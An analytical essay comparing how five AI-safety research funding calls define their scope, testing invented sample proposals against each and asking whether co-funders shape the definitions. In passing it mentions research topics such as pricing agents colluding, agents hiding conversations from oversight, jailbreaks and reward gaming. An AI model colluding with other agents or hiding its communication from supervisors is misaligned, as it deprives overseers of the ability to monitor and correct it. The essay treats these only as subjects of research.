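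ARIA leaves it to industry to make agents capable and aligned, and concentrates on coordination. It thinks researchers can make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. Tomašev and colleagues insist that every agent in the market must be aligned individually. The two views are compatible if ARIA is describing where research can begin and Tomašev and colleagues are describing what must be in place before deployment.

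But better contracts would not always help the public. With a binding private agreement, the ferry agents could fix the fare at £10 without threatening each other. ARIA counts agents' ability to hide the true nature of a conversation from oversight as one of their advantages over people. The joint call partly addresses this by inviting research on detecting collusion and hidden communication, ideally with tools that protect privacy.

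### Terms and exclusions of the multi-agent call

The partners offered up to $10 million in grants lasting one or two years. Exploratory or narrowly focused projects could apply for up to $300,000, and larger or collaborative ones for $300,000 to $1 million. Researchers in any country could apply, but a company could take part only as a partner of a non-profit institution.

The research agenda has four parts:

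- realistic test environments, where researchers can study populations of agents safely
- the science of agent networks, including how groups acquire abilities or goals that no member has
- stress tests of the infrastructure agents use to identify one another, build reputations and make commitments
- methods for monitoring deployed agents, tracing failures to their source and intervening.

The partners especially emphasized the test environments, because without them it would be hard to compare results in the other three areas. They also preferred depth to breadth, so touching on all four areas would not help a proposal.

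Schmidt Sciences and its partners said they excluded topics that other funding already covers, topics that concern only individual agents, and topics that are not technical enough or do not look at the whole system. The examples in the table are invented.

| Excluded work | What it might rule out for the ferries |
|---|---|
| Safety of a single agent | Protecting one company's agent from malicious prompts |
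| Improving capabilities without a clear safety purpose | Agents that predict demand better |
| Cooperation training tested only on single agents or pairs | A less aggressive pricing agent tried against one rival |
| Solutions that need one party to control every agent | One agent that runs both ferries |
| AI that helps people cooperate | A chatbot that mediates between the owners |
| Unequal access to agents and concentration of power | A free pricing agent for small operators |
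| Non-technical work | An essay on who is to blame for high fares |
| Toy systems | The two-fare game itself |
| Existing solutions applied without adaptation | Star ratings designed for human sellers |
| Commercial products | A pricing app for ferry companies |

The exclusion of toy systems would still let a researcher begin with a simple game, provided they had a credible way of extending the result to advanced agents that use tools and remember past dealings. This requirement guards against elegant results that fail in practice, but it also makes projects more expensive, because running many advanced agents for long periods takes a lot of computing power.

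Existing solutions often fail for agents because software is easy to copy. If an agent gets a bad rating, its owner can delete the agent and start a fresh copy within seconds, while a human seller has to live with the rating or slowly build a new reputation.

Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the partners planned to announce awards in the autumn. None appear to be public as of early December, so it is too early to tell how reviewers applied the exclusions.

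### Whether these definitions lose sight of the model

The most obvious complaint is that "beyond the model" can mean almost anything, and it fits the systemic grants fairly well. The AI Safety Institute called their scope "deliberately broad" and suggested topics ranging from insurance and teaching methods to farm drones. Reviewers would struggle to rank a study of self-driving cars against one of public disorder. The institute warned that, because it was likely to receive so many applications, it might shortlist some of them partly at random.

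The institute made the systemic safety call broad to gather ideas and find research groups it did not know about. It planned to use the results to choose larger projects in a second phase. It judged the first phase partly by whether the researchers came to share an understanding of systemic AI safety, so it was partly paying them to work out what the term should mean. That is reasonable for small exploratory grants but would be a poor basis for large ones. The multi-agent call is much less open to criticism for its breadth, because its ten exclusions narrow its subject.

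A more serious worry is that both definitions take attention away from the companies that build the models. Developers have less reason to make output reliable if society has to adapt to it when it isn't. When harm arises from interactions between agents, each developer can say that its own agent worked properly. Google DeepMind may seem to benefit from this shift, because it develops agents and helped to fund a call that excludes the safety of individual agents.

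The ferry example is a partial answer, since the harm remains even when both models work as intended. Fish and colleagues found that prices depend on the agents' instructions, and Bichler and colleagues found that they depend on what an agent can see. Someone at a company makes those choices, so a regulator could still hold that company to account. The call also allows research on how a model's training affects how readily it cooperates, as long as researchers test the effect on a whole population of agents. Judging the funders by this call alone would be unfair, since Schmidt Sciences and ARIA also support the Alignment Project, according to the AI Security Institute.

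The multi-agent fund and the first phase of the systemic grants together total about £11.5 million, less than half of the £27 million that the Alignment Project raised. These amounts give no sign that the two subjects have crowded out research on models.

Hammond and colleagues concede that researchers are far from making even a single advanced system safe, and that problems with many agents are strictly more complex. This gives critics their best argument, because a funder could conclude that the simpler problem should come first. But companies are already deploying agents that interact with one another, and they are unlikely to wait until alignment is solved.

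## Which research each definition admits and excludes

The five definitions are easiest to compare when each is applied to the same research. For instance, a study of collusion between pricing agents clearly fits the 2026 multi-agent call, but it might also fit some of the earlier calls, whose hosts were concerned about quite different harms.

### Eight sample proposals

The proposals below are invented. They include some detail because a small change to a project can make it eligible or ineligible for a call.

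1. Bias audit: a new statistical method for detecting whether a model that ranks job applicants treats men and women differently while an employer is using it.
2. Vision controller: a proof that a car steering by camera stays in its lane under stated conditions, with tests on a small car.
3. Defence against attackers: a way of training a chatbot to resist jailbreaks.
4. Reverse-engineering: an exploration of a language model's internal workings, in search of behaviour nobody expected.
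5. Supervision theory: a mathematical account, without experiments, of how people can supervise AI systems more able than themselves.
6. Factual accuracy: further training that makes a chatbot answer more standard test questions correctly.
7. Image tracing: software that lets newspapers sign their photographs and lets readers trace a picture to its source. It contains no machine learning.
8. Collusion study: experiments in which language-model agents from different firms, with tools and a memory of past dealings, set prices in a realistic simulated market.

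"In" means a proposal fits the call's aim and meets its conditions, and "out" means it doesn't fit the aim or fails a condition. "Unclear" means the text doesn't settle the question. The verdicts assume that each team meets the host's eligibility rules.

| Proposal | Fairness (2021) | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (2023) | Systemic grants (2024) | Alignment Project (2025) | Multi-agent (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
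| Bias audit | In | Unclear | Out | Out | Out |
| Vision controller | Out | In | Out | Unclear | Out |
| Defence against attackers | Out | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Reverse-engineering | Out | Out | Out | In | Out |
| Supervision theory | Out | Out | Unclear | In | Out |
| Factual accuracy | Out | Out | Out | Unclear | Out |
| Image tracing | Out | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Collusion study | Out | Unclear | In | Unclear | In |

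Only the collusion study clearly fits two calls, and no call clearly admits the work on factual accuracy. Each of the other six proposals clearly fits just one call. In practice the choice was even narrower, because no two of these calls were open at the same time.

The column totals are weak evidence of which call is broadest, because they depend on the choice of samples. If the list included five kinds of bias audit, the fairness call would look broadest.

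### Four reasons to turn away a jailbreak defence

Four of the calls exclude the defence against attackers, each for a different reason. In 2021 NSF required projects to be clearly driven by fairness, which this one is not. In 2023 NSF excluded research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries. The AI Safety Institute treated technical fixes to a model as "model safety", which it contrasted with systemic safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* for the 2026 call lists defences against jailbreaks under single-agent safety.

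The reason matters if the team wants to revise its proposal. If it studied attacks that spread from one firm's agent to another's, the proposal would fit the 2026 call, in which the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners invited research on how attacks propagate between agents and how well a network resists a hostile minority. NSF's 2023 exclusion would still apply, because the research would still involve attackers. If the team instead built a tool that helped a power company detect AI-assisted cyberattacks, the project would match one of the AI Safety Institute's examples of systemic research.

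Of the five, only the Alignment Project admits the defence as it stands. The AI Security Institute told applicants that security work was in scope if they linked it to AI safety and security risks. Its agenda also lists an adversary's worst-case prompt among the things that can make alignment fail.

### Topics that a required section keeps out

The reverse-engineering project and the supervision theory both match interests that NSF stated in 2023, yet neither could meet the call's requirements.

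The reverse-engineering team has no particular safety property in mind, so it would have little to write under Rationale. NSF also planned to count the programme a success if developers could explain informally why a system is safe to deploy and then support that explanation with rigorous evidence. An exploration might produce neither. The team could fix its proposal by choosing a property in advance, such as the model never revealing a patient's name, and using what it learns about the model's workings to check it. That would be a reasonable project, but no longer an open-ended exploration.

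The supervision theory has a similar problem under Validation. It concerns supervisors who make mistakes, so it could well address "reliability under human error", one of NSF's examples of safety. However, a theorist who plans no experiments could not meet the requirement to test an actual system.

Both projects fit the Alignment Project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the fund would cover interpretability as well as alignment and control. The AI Security Institute (AISI) had no preference between theoretical and empirical work. Supervision was also a particular focus of the agenda. *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, a post on LessWrong, explained that many of the agenda's alignment questions concerned debate and "scalable oversight". AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* describes scalable oversight as ways of judging AI on tasks that people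 lack the expertise, money or time to judge directly.

It is unclear whether the systemic grants admit the supervision theory, for two reasons. The AI Safety Institute said it was "less interested" in distant capabilities but did not exclude them. It also did not say whether it groups the people who supervise a model with the model or with society. The multi-agent call is clearer because it excludes oversight of a single agent and admits methods for overseeing many agents.

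### Accuracy and the origin of images

Explicit wording in the calls rules out work on factual accuracy more often than any other sample project. The AI Safety Institute used it as its example of out-of-scope research. In 2023, NSF excluded safety gained through better performance and gave accuracy on standard tasks as its example. The multi-agent call excludes the project both because it concerns a single model and because it mainly improves that model's abilities.

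Research on factual accuracy is most likely to qualify under the Alignment Project. The AI Security Institute accepted proposals on deception and on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. It did not say whether ordinary mistakes also count, such as a chatbot repeating a wrong date it has learned. Better scores on standard questions are also poor evidence that a model will be honest on questions nobody can check.

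Image tracing, by contrast, closely matches the AI Safety Institute's example of systemic work, which was building trust in legitimate content. It does not fit NSF's 2023 call, because it has no learned component to describe under Components. The Alignment Project also excludes it, because that fund covers what AI systems do or attempt, and an image generator that produces a fake for a forger is doing what its user intends.

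In their multi-agent call, the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners asked for watermarks and other methods of attributing an output to a particular agent. The call could cover software that shows which company's agent altered a photograph, but not a newspaper's signature on the original, because that involves no interacting agents.

### Cases where the text does not decide

The bias audit fits the fairness call's topic list, which includes statistical methods for detecting bias in a running system. It qualifies only because its method is new, since NSF required computational innovation. An audit that counted the men and women a model recommends and applied a textbook test would not qualify, however much discrimination it found.

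A team could also fit the audit to NSF's 2023 headings. It might set a maximum gap between the error rates for men and women, describe the jobs and applicants for which the limit holds, and test the method on a working hiring system. It is unclear whether such a gap would count as a safety failure. NSF left its list of safety notions open, but the examples all concern reliability and none mentions discrimination.

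The collusion study raises the same doubt. The pricing agents would be the components, and the requirement might be that prices stay within 5 per cent of the competitive level. NSF named finance among its fields, but the call did not make clear whether overcharging customers is unsafe or merely undesirable.

UK AISI invited economists to find incentives that direct strategic AI agents towards "desirable equilibria", and the collusion study fits that description rather well. But in-scope projects also had to address actions that threaten collective security, and high ferry fares pose little threat to it. A study of agents that colluded to hide from their supervisors would fit much better. UK AISI also accepted vision models where applicants could show relevance to AI safety, but it did not say whether a failure like the vision controller's, where one car leaves its lane, was relevant enough.

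Some of this vagueness was deliberate. The AI Security Institute encouraged uncertain applicants to apply and said it would decide whether their proposals were in scope. This helps newcomers, but it leaves part of the definition to staff judgement instead of setting it out in the published text. Applications had to pass all five criteria, including relevance.

The two calls that clearly admit the collusion study differ on how realistic it must be. The AI Safety Institute asked how researchers could test theories of AI collusion in different parts of the economy, and set no minimum standard for the agents. The 2026 call from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners excluded toy systems, and the study might count as one if its agents had no tools or memory.

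### Three ways of excluding a project

A host can exclude a project because of its subject, what the application contains or who the applicant is. In the table below, a stated exclusion is any scope clause that rules out a kind of work, either by naming it or by setting a condition it fails. If a proposal fails both a scope clause and a required section, it counts under the scope clause.

| Call | Proposals out | Stated exclusion | Required section alone |
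|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Systemic grants | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Alignment Project | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | 7 | 7 | 0 |

Stated exclusions account for 24 of the 26 rejections. In the fairness call, one condition explains every rejection, although the supervision theory would also fail the requirement to embed innovations in real systems. For the systemic grants, the distinction between models and society explains every rejection. In the multi-agent call, the exclusion of single-agent safety is enough to rule out most of the samples.

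Only two cases depend on a call's required sections. Both are in NSF's 2023 call, and they are the ones a reader is most likely to get wrong. Someone who skimmed the call for "reverse-engineering" would expect the exploration to be welcome. The Alignment Project lists few exclusions, so its staff made most of the decisions about what to admit when they read the outlines.

The table leaves out rules on who may apply because its verdicts are for eligible teams. Those rules can matter as much as the subject, so the next table shows whether three applicants could lead a project that fits.

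| Applicant | Fairness | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Systemic grants | Alignment Project | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sociologist at an American university, without computing expertise | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computer scientist at an Indian university | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| British software company | No | No | Yes | With some funders | No |

Both NSF calls accepted proposals only from American universities and non-profit research organisations. The AI Safety Institute required a lead based in the UK. Partners abroad could receive up to 30 per cent of a grant, or £60,000 of the maximum £200,000. The Alignment Project accepted researchers from any country, but the lead needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most doctoral students. The AI Security Institute said it would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation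 that could receive the money.

These rules affect which of the eight proposals an applicant could lead. An American computer scientist could lead six of them in at least one call that clearly admits the subject. The Indian computer scientist could lead four: the defence against attackers, the reverse-engineering, the supervision theory and the collusion study. The Indian researcher could submit the vision controller only to the Alignment Project, and it is unclear whether that call admits the subject. The collusion study's subject fits two calls, but the British company could lead it only under the systemic grants and the Indian researcher only under the multi-agent call.

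### The Stanford optimiser

Published awards offer a partial check on these readings. An award for work that a rule seems to exclude can show that reviewers applied the rule more loosely than its wording suggests. It is much harder to detect when reviewers applied a rule more strictly, because the funders do not publish the proposals they rejected.

The Alignment Project awarded a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford for work on optimisers. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, according to UK AISI.

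A simple example shows why this could help with alignment. Suppose training can end in either of two solutions that score equally well, a simple misaligned one and a more complex aligned one, and the known distribution gives the aligned one a probability of 0.1. The chance that at least one of *n* independent training runs reaches it is

1 − 0.9ⁿ,

which is about 65 per cent for 10 runs and passes 90 per cent at 22. A developer who does not know the 0.1 cannot work this out. Even one who does must still find a way to recognise the aligned solution, since both have the same score. It would be better to shift the distribution itself, and the Stanford team plans to examine whether it can steer training towards complex, aligned solutions.

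The team will also test whether a change to the attention blocks, a central part of most language models, makes training faster and improves performance. That half of the project could have been ruled out by NSF's 2023 exclusion of safety gained through better performance, because an optimiser that trains any model faster is useful even to a company with no interest in safety.

The exclusion would not necessarily have ruled the project out. Because of the word "primarily", the team could have argued that predictability was the main aim and speed a secondary benefit. A known probability distribution is also close to the kind of mathematical statement, with error bounds, that NSF wanted, though the team would also have had to state a safety property for a particular system. By contrast, the project would be ineligible for the multi-agent call because it concerns individual models. The Cooperative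 AI Foundation and its partners also reject work whose main contribution is better performance, "regardless of framing".

LawZero's grant from the same fund is relevant to the factual accuracy proposal, because helping a model separate fact from opinion sounds like an attempt to improve accuracy. The project probably qualified because of its further purpose, which is to keep the model from picking up undesirable behaviour. The sample team might qualify for the same reason, but it would need to show that its training affects more than test scores.

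### Other awards near a boundary

The University of Virginia's project helps show which adversarial research NSF admitted in 2023. *CRASH* (Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl, 2024) uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error, to control the other road users in a driving simulator. These simulated drivers represent rare bad luck on the road rather than a real attacker. The sample defence also uses hostile tests, but it is excluded because real people are behind the hostile prompts. Another award, *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, also addresses accidents rather than attacks, promising protection from "accidental failures" such as collisions with cyclists. It is the closest match to the vision controller, which is typical of a programme that, according to Alur (2025), was prompted by autonomous systems and robotics.

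Two other awards from 2023 suggest that NSF's call is slightly wider than the table shows. NSF listed preventing bias and discrimination among the benefits of the project at UCLA and the University of Illinois. This makes the bias audit slightly more likely to qualify, although listing a benefit in a summary doesn't make it the property a team sets out to verify. Harvard's award went to a project with "A Theoretical Lens" in its title, so theoretical work could win funding. But the Harvard team tied its theory to methods for deploying systems like ChatGPT, and the sample supervision theory has no such link.

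The AI Security Institute applied the definition for the systemic grants even more loosely. It funded an Oxford project on the evaluation and certification of AI agents that work through a computer's operating system. The institute grouped this project with others on securing AI infrastructure, although evaluating an AI system sounds like model safety. The "out" verdicts for the jailbreak defence and the vision controller are therefore less certain than the wording of the call suggests. A second award, to researchers at Oxford, McGill University and the Canadian institute Mila, is for trustworthy AI agents that deal with "information veracity". It falls between the accuracy project and image tracing. Like the accuracy project, it requires agents that are good at judging facts, but the institute's summary describes tools that, like image tracing, help users assess content.

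The Duke University project on seizures is the clearest borderline case in the fairness programme, because its summary did not mention discrimination. Explainability was on NSF's topic list, and the reviewers may have thought that was enough. If so, a reverse-engineering project might have had some chance in 2021, provided its lead had a real system to use the results in.

The multi-agent call has no public awards, but one of the systemic grants suggests what kind of proposal its reviewers may find hard to judge. A University of Edinburgh team is studying AI agents in competitive and cooperative games, partly to see how collusion can emerge when no designer intended it. The subject fits the 2026 call almost perfectly, but the use of games might not, unless the team had a convincing way to extend its findings to realistic markets.

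## Whether the definition follows the co-funder

NSF asked for research on fairness when its partner was Amazon, and on assurance when its partners were Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The co-funder's interests may set the definition. A company that needs its customers' trust would want research on fairness, and a philanthropy that worries about advanced AI would want evidence that powerful systems are safe. Or funders may join calls whose definition already suits them, in which case the match shows only how they choose their partners.

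### Influence or matching

Both explanations predict that a call will resemble what its co-funder cares about, so finding a resemblance hardly helps to decide between them. Suppose a resemblance would turn up 90 per cent of the time if co-funders set definitions (influence) and 80 per cent of the time if they join calls that suit them (matching). Someone who thinks the two equally likely and then finds a resemblance should put the probability of influence at

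0.9/(0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

Evidence about timing would be far more informative. Suppose early drafts showed that the host had settled the definition before the co-funder arrived. If the chance of finding this were 10 per cent under influence and 80 per cent under matching, the probability of influence would fall from 0.5 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 0.11.

| Evidence | Expected under influence | Expected under matching |
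|---|---|---|
| The host's work without the co-funder | Lacks the main ideas | Already contains them |
| The co-funder's other joint calls | Much the same definition | Possibly different, if the co-funder has several interests |
| What the co-funder asks for alone | Few conflicts with the joint call | Some conflicts, which the co-funder tolerates |
| Drafts from before and after the co-funder joined | Large changes | Small changes |

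Both explanations can also be partly true. A co-funder might pick a subject that the host already likes and then bargain over the details.

### NSF with and without its partners

The two NSF calls are the closest thing here to an experiment, because both came from the agency's computing directorate but had different co-funders. But the staff changed too, and none of the three programme officers NSF named as contacts in 2021 was among the four it named in 2023. The directorate for social and behavioural sciences sponsored only the fairness call, which may be why psychology and economics feature in that call and not in the other. Government policy had also changed in the two years between the calls.

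NSF's other AI partnerships fit the same pattern. According to NSF's *A strong S&E ecosystem depends on partnerships*, it worked with Intel on machine learning for wireless networks and with the military agency DARPA on hardware for real-time machine learning. Each subject is close to the partner's work. But Intel probably would not have funded a programme unrelated to its work, and NSF probably would not have asked it to, so matching predicts the same pattern.

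A better test is to look at what NSF funded alone. In 2018 it launched Formal Methods in the Field, a programme of its own for building computer systems with mathematical guarantees of correctness. Research teams had to pair experts in such methods with people from other areas of computing. Compared with that programme, the 2023 call differs as follows:

- NSF kept the demand for a precise specification and rigorous evidence.
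- It softened the reliance on proof by accepting experiments as evidence, and it replaced the pairing rule with the looser aim of creating a community that combines system design with rigorous reasoning.
- It added systems that skilfully pursue the wrong objective, AI that grows rapidly and acquires new abilities, and the reverse-engineering of models to find unexpected behaviour.

Most of the 2023 definition of safety therefore has a precedent in work that NSF funded alone, which favours matching over influence by the co-funder. Such influence is most plausible in the additions.

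The fairness call also has a precedent, an NSF letter that invited proposals on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency without a company's involvement. In the joint call, fairness became the main subject, with transparency and accountability as topics within it. Ethics remained mainly in the topic of ethical decision-making systems. The joint programme also put more weight on real systems. NSF said this would let technology companies apply the results "rapidly and efficiently", a reason that would appeal to any business. Amazon may have asked for that emphasis, or NSF may have thought it a natural reason to work with a company.

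### What Open Philanthropy asked for alone

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, issued its own call in 2021, shortly before the joint one. The call sought work on alignment, which Open Philanthropy described as building systems that are more capable than their designers but still robustly try to do what those designers intended. Open Philanthropy spent $16.6 million on the resulting projects, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022). Its larger second call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), had about $40 million and 21 research areas. The table compares these two calls with the one it funded through NSF.

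| What Open Philanthropy wanted alone | What NSF's 2023 call contains | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to estimate the probability of rare misbehaviour (2025) | Resilience to rare, extreme losses | Kept |
| Monitors that catch harmful actions (2025) | Monitoring for unexpected behaviour, including after deployment | Kept |
| Misaligned goals as the main concern (both) | Unintended objectives, as one item in a list of failures | Softened |
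| Interpretability, as one of four directions in 2021 and seven of 21 areas in 2025 | Interpretability, as something that safety may require "in some instances" | Softened |
| Better human feedback, and truthful and honest AI (2021) | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Relevance to language models (2025) | Any system with learned components | Dropped |
| Inputs that make a model misbehave, as a favourite topic (2025) | Exclusion of work on securing systems against adversaries | Mostly reversed |

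The joint call and the 2025 call were two years apart, so some of these differences may reflect what Open Philanthropy learned in between. For example, none of its four research directions in 2021 was about attacks, but popular chatbots later made jailbreaks a much more prominent problem.

Even so, the number of conflicts makes it unlikely that Open Philanthropy dictated the text. It gave NSF $5 million and had recently spent more than three times that on its own call, so it had little need to fund alignment through the agency. It also had a separate interest in assurance. It gave the National Academies $309,441 for research on machine learning in safety-critical environments and filed that grant, like the one to NSF, under potential risks from advanced AI.

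The wording is better evidence of influence. In 2021 Open Philanthropy used the phrase "competent misgeneralization" for a model that skilfully pursues an undesirable objective in situations unlike its training. NSF's phrase, "competently achieving unintended objectives", is very similar. Whoever wrote it probably knew the alignment literature, but so do many people outside Open Philanthropy. Researchers and advisers can also carry ideas from one funder to another. Surya Ganguli of Stanford, for instance, won money for interpretability under the 2021 call and later a grant from the Alignment Project, which Open Philanthropy does not fund.

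The joint call also took "a year of negotiation", according to the LessWrong post announcing it, *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*. This is evidence against the simplest version of matching, in which a co-funder signs up to a finished text, although the parties may have spent much of the year on money and legal terms. The announcement describes Open Philanthropy's support as essential to creating the opportunity.

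If that is right, Open Philanthropy could have influenced which definition NSF used, even if NSF staff wrote every word of it. An agency has more ideas for programmes than it can afford, so a partner that pays for one helps decide which ideas become calls.

The post interpreted the rule against safety gained through better performance as excluding research that would greatly speed up AI progress, a common worry among alignment researchers. A commenter objected that the wording is narrower, and argued that a tool for understanding models could be in scope even if it improved their abilities more than their safety. If anyone in the negotiations asked NSF to exclude everything that speeds up AI, they got a much milder rule.

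NSF also left out the scale of harm that matters most to its partner, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Coefficient Giving's separate call on AI governance excludes work that lacks major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A project to make a campus shuttle brake in time would clearly fail a test like that, but it fits NSF's call, which allowed alignment research without requiring it. The 2023 awards went mostly to work on physical systems, which suggests that the omission affected what was funded.

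### The same money behind different definitions

Amazon's joint calls differ from one another. The company helped pay for research on fairness from 2019, and in 2025 its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, backed the Alignment Project. So a co-funder does not always set the same definition, though it may sometimes set one. A vice president in the Alexa group announced the fairness programme, and the cloud business may have had different priorities six years later.

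Amazon Web Services also had less reason to care about the call's wording. It offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*), which researchers can use for experiments on almost any kind of safety. It was one of eight founding partners, so it probably had less bargaining power than when it was NSF's only partner and had promised half the money.

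Amazon's independent funding is broader than either joint call. In 2021 NSF told applicants that the Amazon Research Awards, the company's own grant scheme, were a separate source of money for fairness research. Amazon has also used the scheme to fund automated reasoning, in which software proves facts about other software, and which is closer to assurance. Because Amazon had both interests, it could have joined either NSF call without asking for a different definition. It may have chosen fairness because that was the subject NSF was ready to discuss in 2019.

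Schmidt Sciences has backed an even wider range. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists projects funded by its Science of Trustworthy AI programme. Judging by their titles, these include studies of how to stop models from gaming their rewards and whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Most of the titles would fit the Alignment Project, which Schmidt Sciences co-funded, while one project, on safe reasoning in robots, would fit NSF's 2023 call. NSF and Amazon also used the word "trustworthy", but mainly to mean fair, transparent and accountable.

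In 2026 Schmidt Sciences hosted the multi-agent call, which excludes nearly all of this work because the work concerns individual models. Yet the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners presented the call as an extension of the Science of Trustworthy AI programme. They also left out topics that other funding covers, so the call's definition of AI safety reflects a division of labour as well as what they consider dangerous. ARIA likewise backed both the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call.

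The multi-agent call is also the best evidence that co-funders can shape a definition, since the partners openly drew on one another's papers. They did not copy the papers unchanged:

| Partner's earlier position | What the joint call did with it |
|---|---|
| Cooperative AI Foundation: interacting agents can collude, come into conflict or destabilise one another | Kept these risks as central topics |
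| ARIA: new infrastructure should let agents make secure contracts | Kept contracts and commitments, but preferred to strengthen existing infrastructure |
| Google DeepMind: circuit breakers should slow or stop agents when activity surges | Kept them as a research topic |
| Google DeepMind: each agent in the market must also be aligned individually | Dropped, because single-agent safety was out of scope |

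The change to ARIA's position is the most revealing. The partners judged that testing and improving the infrastructure companies increasingly depend on would be more practical than replacing it. A co-funder that controlled the text would not have needed to give way on this. But the partners presumably came together because all of them had already written about interacting agents, so their shared interest probably explains the choice of subject, and their influence on one another the details.

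### Two more schemes

In January 2024 NSF announced a programme called Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies, or ReDDDoT, with five philanthropic partners, including the Ford Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It offered $16 million for work that takes account of a technology's ethical, legal and social effects from the start, and covered biotechnology and disaster prevention as well as AI. This focus is closer to that of the fairness programme and the British systemic grants than to that of the 2023 call.

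ReDDDoT came less than a year after the call with Open Philanthropy, so the passage of time is a weaker explanation for their different definitions. The definition again changed along with the kind of partner. However, ReDDDoT also came from a different directorate, which Congress created in 2022 to turn research into practical benefits.

The AI Safety Fund (AISF) is mainly an industry effort. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up in October 2023 through their association, the Frontier Model Forum, with several philanthropic donors and more than $10 million. It concentrates on evaluating dangerous abilities in advanced models. In one call, AISF planned to support eight to ten projects on biosecurity and cybersecurity at $350,000 to $600,000 each. The topics included forecasting AI's effect on cyber operations.

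None of the five main calls puts dangerous abilities at the centre of its definition. A definition centred on them suits the four companies well, because they sell advanced models and need to know what those models can do before releasing them. It would also suit a government worried about cyberattacks. Companies have now funded work on fairness, alignment, multi-agent safety and dangerous abilities, so company funding alone is a poor guide to how a call defines AI safety.

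The McGovern Foundation is a clearer counterexample than Amazon because it backed both schemes. Within about three months, it appeared as a partner in a fund for testing dangerous abilities and in a programme on responsible technology. A foundation can care about both, so its support for them doesn't have to reflect a change of era or management.

### Who chose the winners and who saw the proposals

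The formal rules gave co-funders very different roles once applications arrived.

| Co-funder | Contribution | Part in selection | Access to information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, with NSF | Half of the pledged money | None | Summary figures, winners' names and NSF budget requests, and reports that Amazon could ask for itself |
| Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, with NSF | $5 million of a planned $20 million | Observers only | Proposals, unattributed reviews, panel summaries and NSF's project reports |
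| EPSRC and Innovate UK, with the AI Safety Institute | Staff time | Ran the review, while the institute made the final choice | Applications and reviews |
| Founding partners of the Alignment Project | Money, investment or computing | Could score applications by their own criteria | Applications they chose to review |

NSF's treatment of Amazon makes sense as a precaution because proposals contain unpublished ideas that a technology company could use in its own products. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures are less likely to compete with applicants. NSF also told researchers not to share anything confidential in their reports to Amazon.

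A co-funder's role in choosing winners is a poor guide to its influence over the definition. Amazon had no say over the winners, yet its announcement of the programme closely matches the text of the call. The Alignment Project's partners had much more say over the winners, but the AI Security Institute's own alignment team set the agenda.

Co-funders can also attach conditions unrelated to the subject of the research. Davidson reported that the Canadian AI Safety Institute offered the Alignment Project up to $1 million specifically for research in Canada. This condition limited where some of the money could go without changing what counted as alignment.

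### Why a ban on choosing winners is not enough

NSF answered its critics in 2019 by pointing out that Amazon would not select proposals. But a project has to get through two stages. It must fit the call, and then it must beat the other projects that fit:

P(funded) = P(fits the call) × P(funded, if it fits).

A ban on choosing winners protects only the second stage. Suppose 100 equally good teams want to study face recognition. Sixty want to make it more accurate for people with darker skin, and 40 want to find out whether police should use it at all. The host can afford 12 awards. If the call is open to every team, each has a 12 per cent chance. If the call requires a new algorithm, the 60 technical teams each have a 20 per cent chance and the other 40 have none. This happens even if the reviewers are impartial and the company that makes the software never sees a proposal.

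The drafting stage also affects which projects are submitted, because researchers who read the call and conclude that their work does not fit will not apply. Rejection figures do not count these projects. An auditor might suspect bias if critical projects had a low success rate, but if no such projects are submitted, it looks like a lack of interest.

A host could have good reasons to let a partner help with the call's text. Amazon's engineers knew which fairness problems arise in real speech recognisers, and Open Philanthropy's staff had already run a call on alignment. NSF now openly offers partners this role. In the design stage of its current process, NSF and its partners "co-develop the program focus" and decide how involved the partner will be with proposals and grantees. A partner can also join an existing programme or propose a new track within it.

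Two examples date from about the time of the 2023 call. NSF's *TIP overview for Industry Partnership Summit* (2023) describes an AI partnership in which several companies would make annual unrestricted donations and have input into the request for proposals. Outside AI, five companies, including PepsiCo and IBM, co-funded a call on sustainable polymers and "worked with NSF to craft the solicitation", according to *From workshop to working together* by Boccanfuso, who runs UIDP, an organisation that brings universities and companies together.

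These cases make it more plausible that Amazon and Open Philanthropy helped with the drafting, but they do not prove it. NSF set up the office that now manages such partnerships only in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report*, so NSF staff may have negotiated the two earlier calls less systematically.

### What drafting records would show

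The most useful document would be a dated draft of the call from before the co-funder joined. If NSF staff had already chosen fairness over broader themes when they first spoke to Amazon, matching would explain most of the definition. Amazon would have influenced the definition if NSF had planned a call on trustworthy AI and Amazon had asked staff to narrow it. Drafts with comments could also show who added the emphasis on real systems in 2019 or the phrase about unintended objectives in 2023.

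A funder can make some of this public, as Open Philanthropy did when it posted a draft of its 2021 call on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, and asked for comments. It said it was unlikely to add or remove research directions but was open to other changes. The draft capped grants at $750,000 and set a deadline of 1 December. The final version raised the cap to $1 million and moved the deadline to 10 January. Readers can see that the terms became more generous after the funder had largely settled the subject, but they can't tell whether the comments caused the changes.

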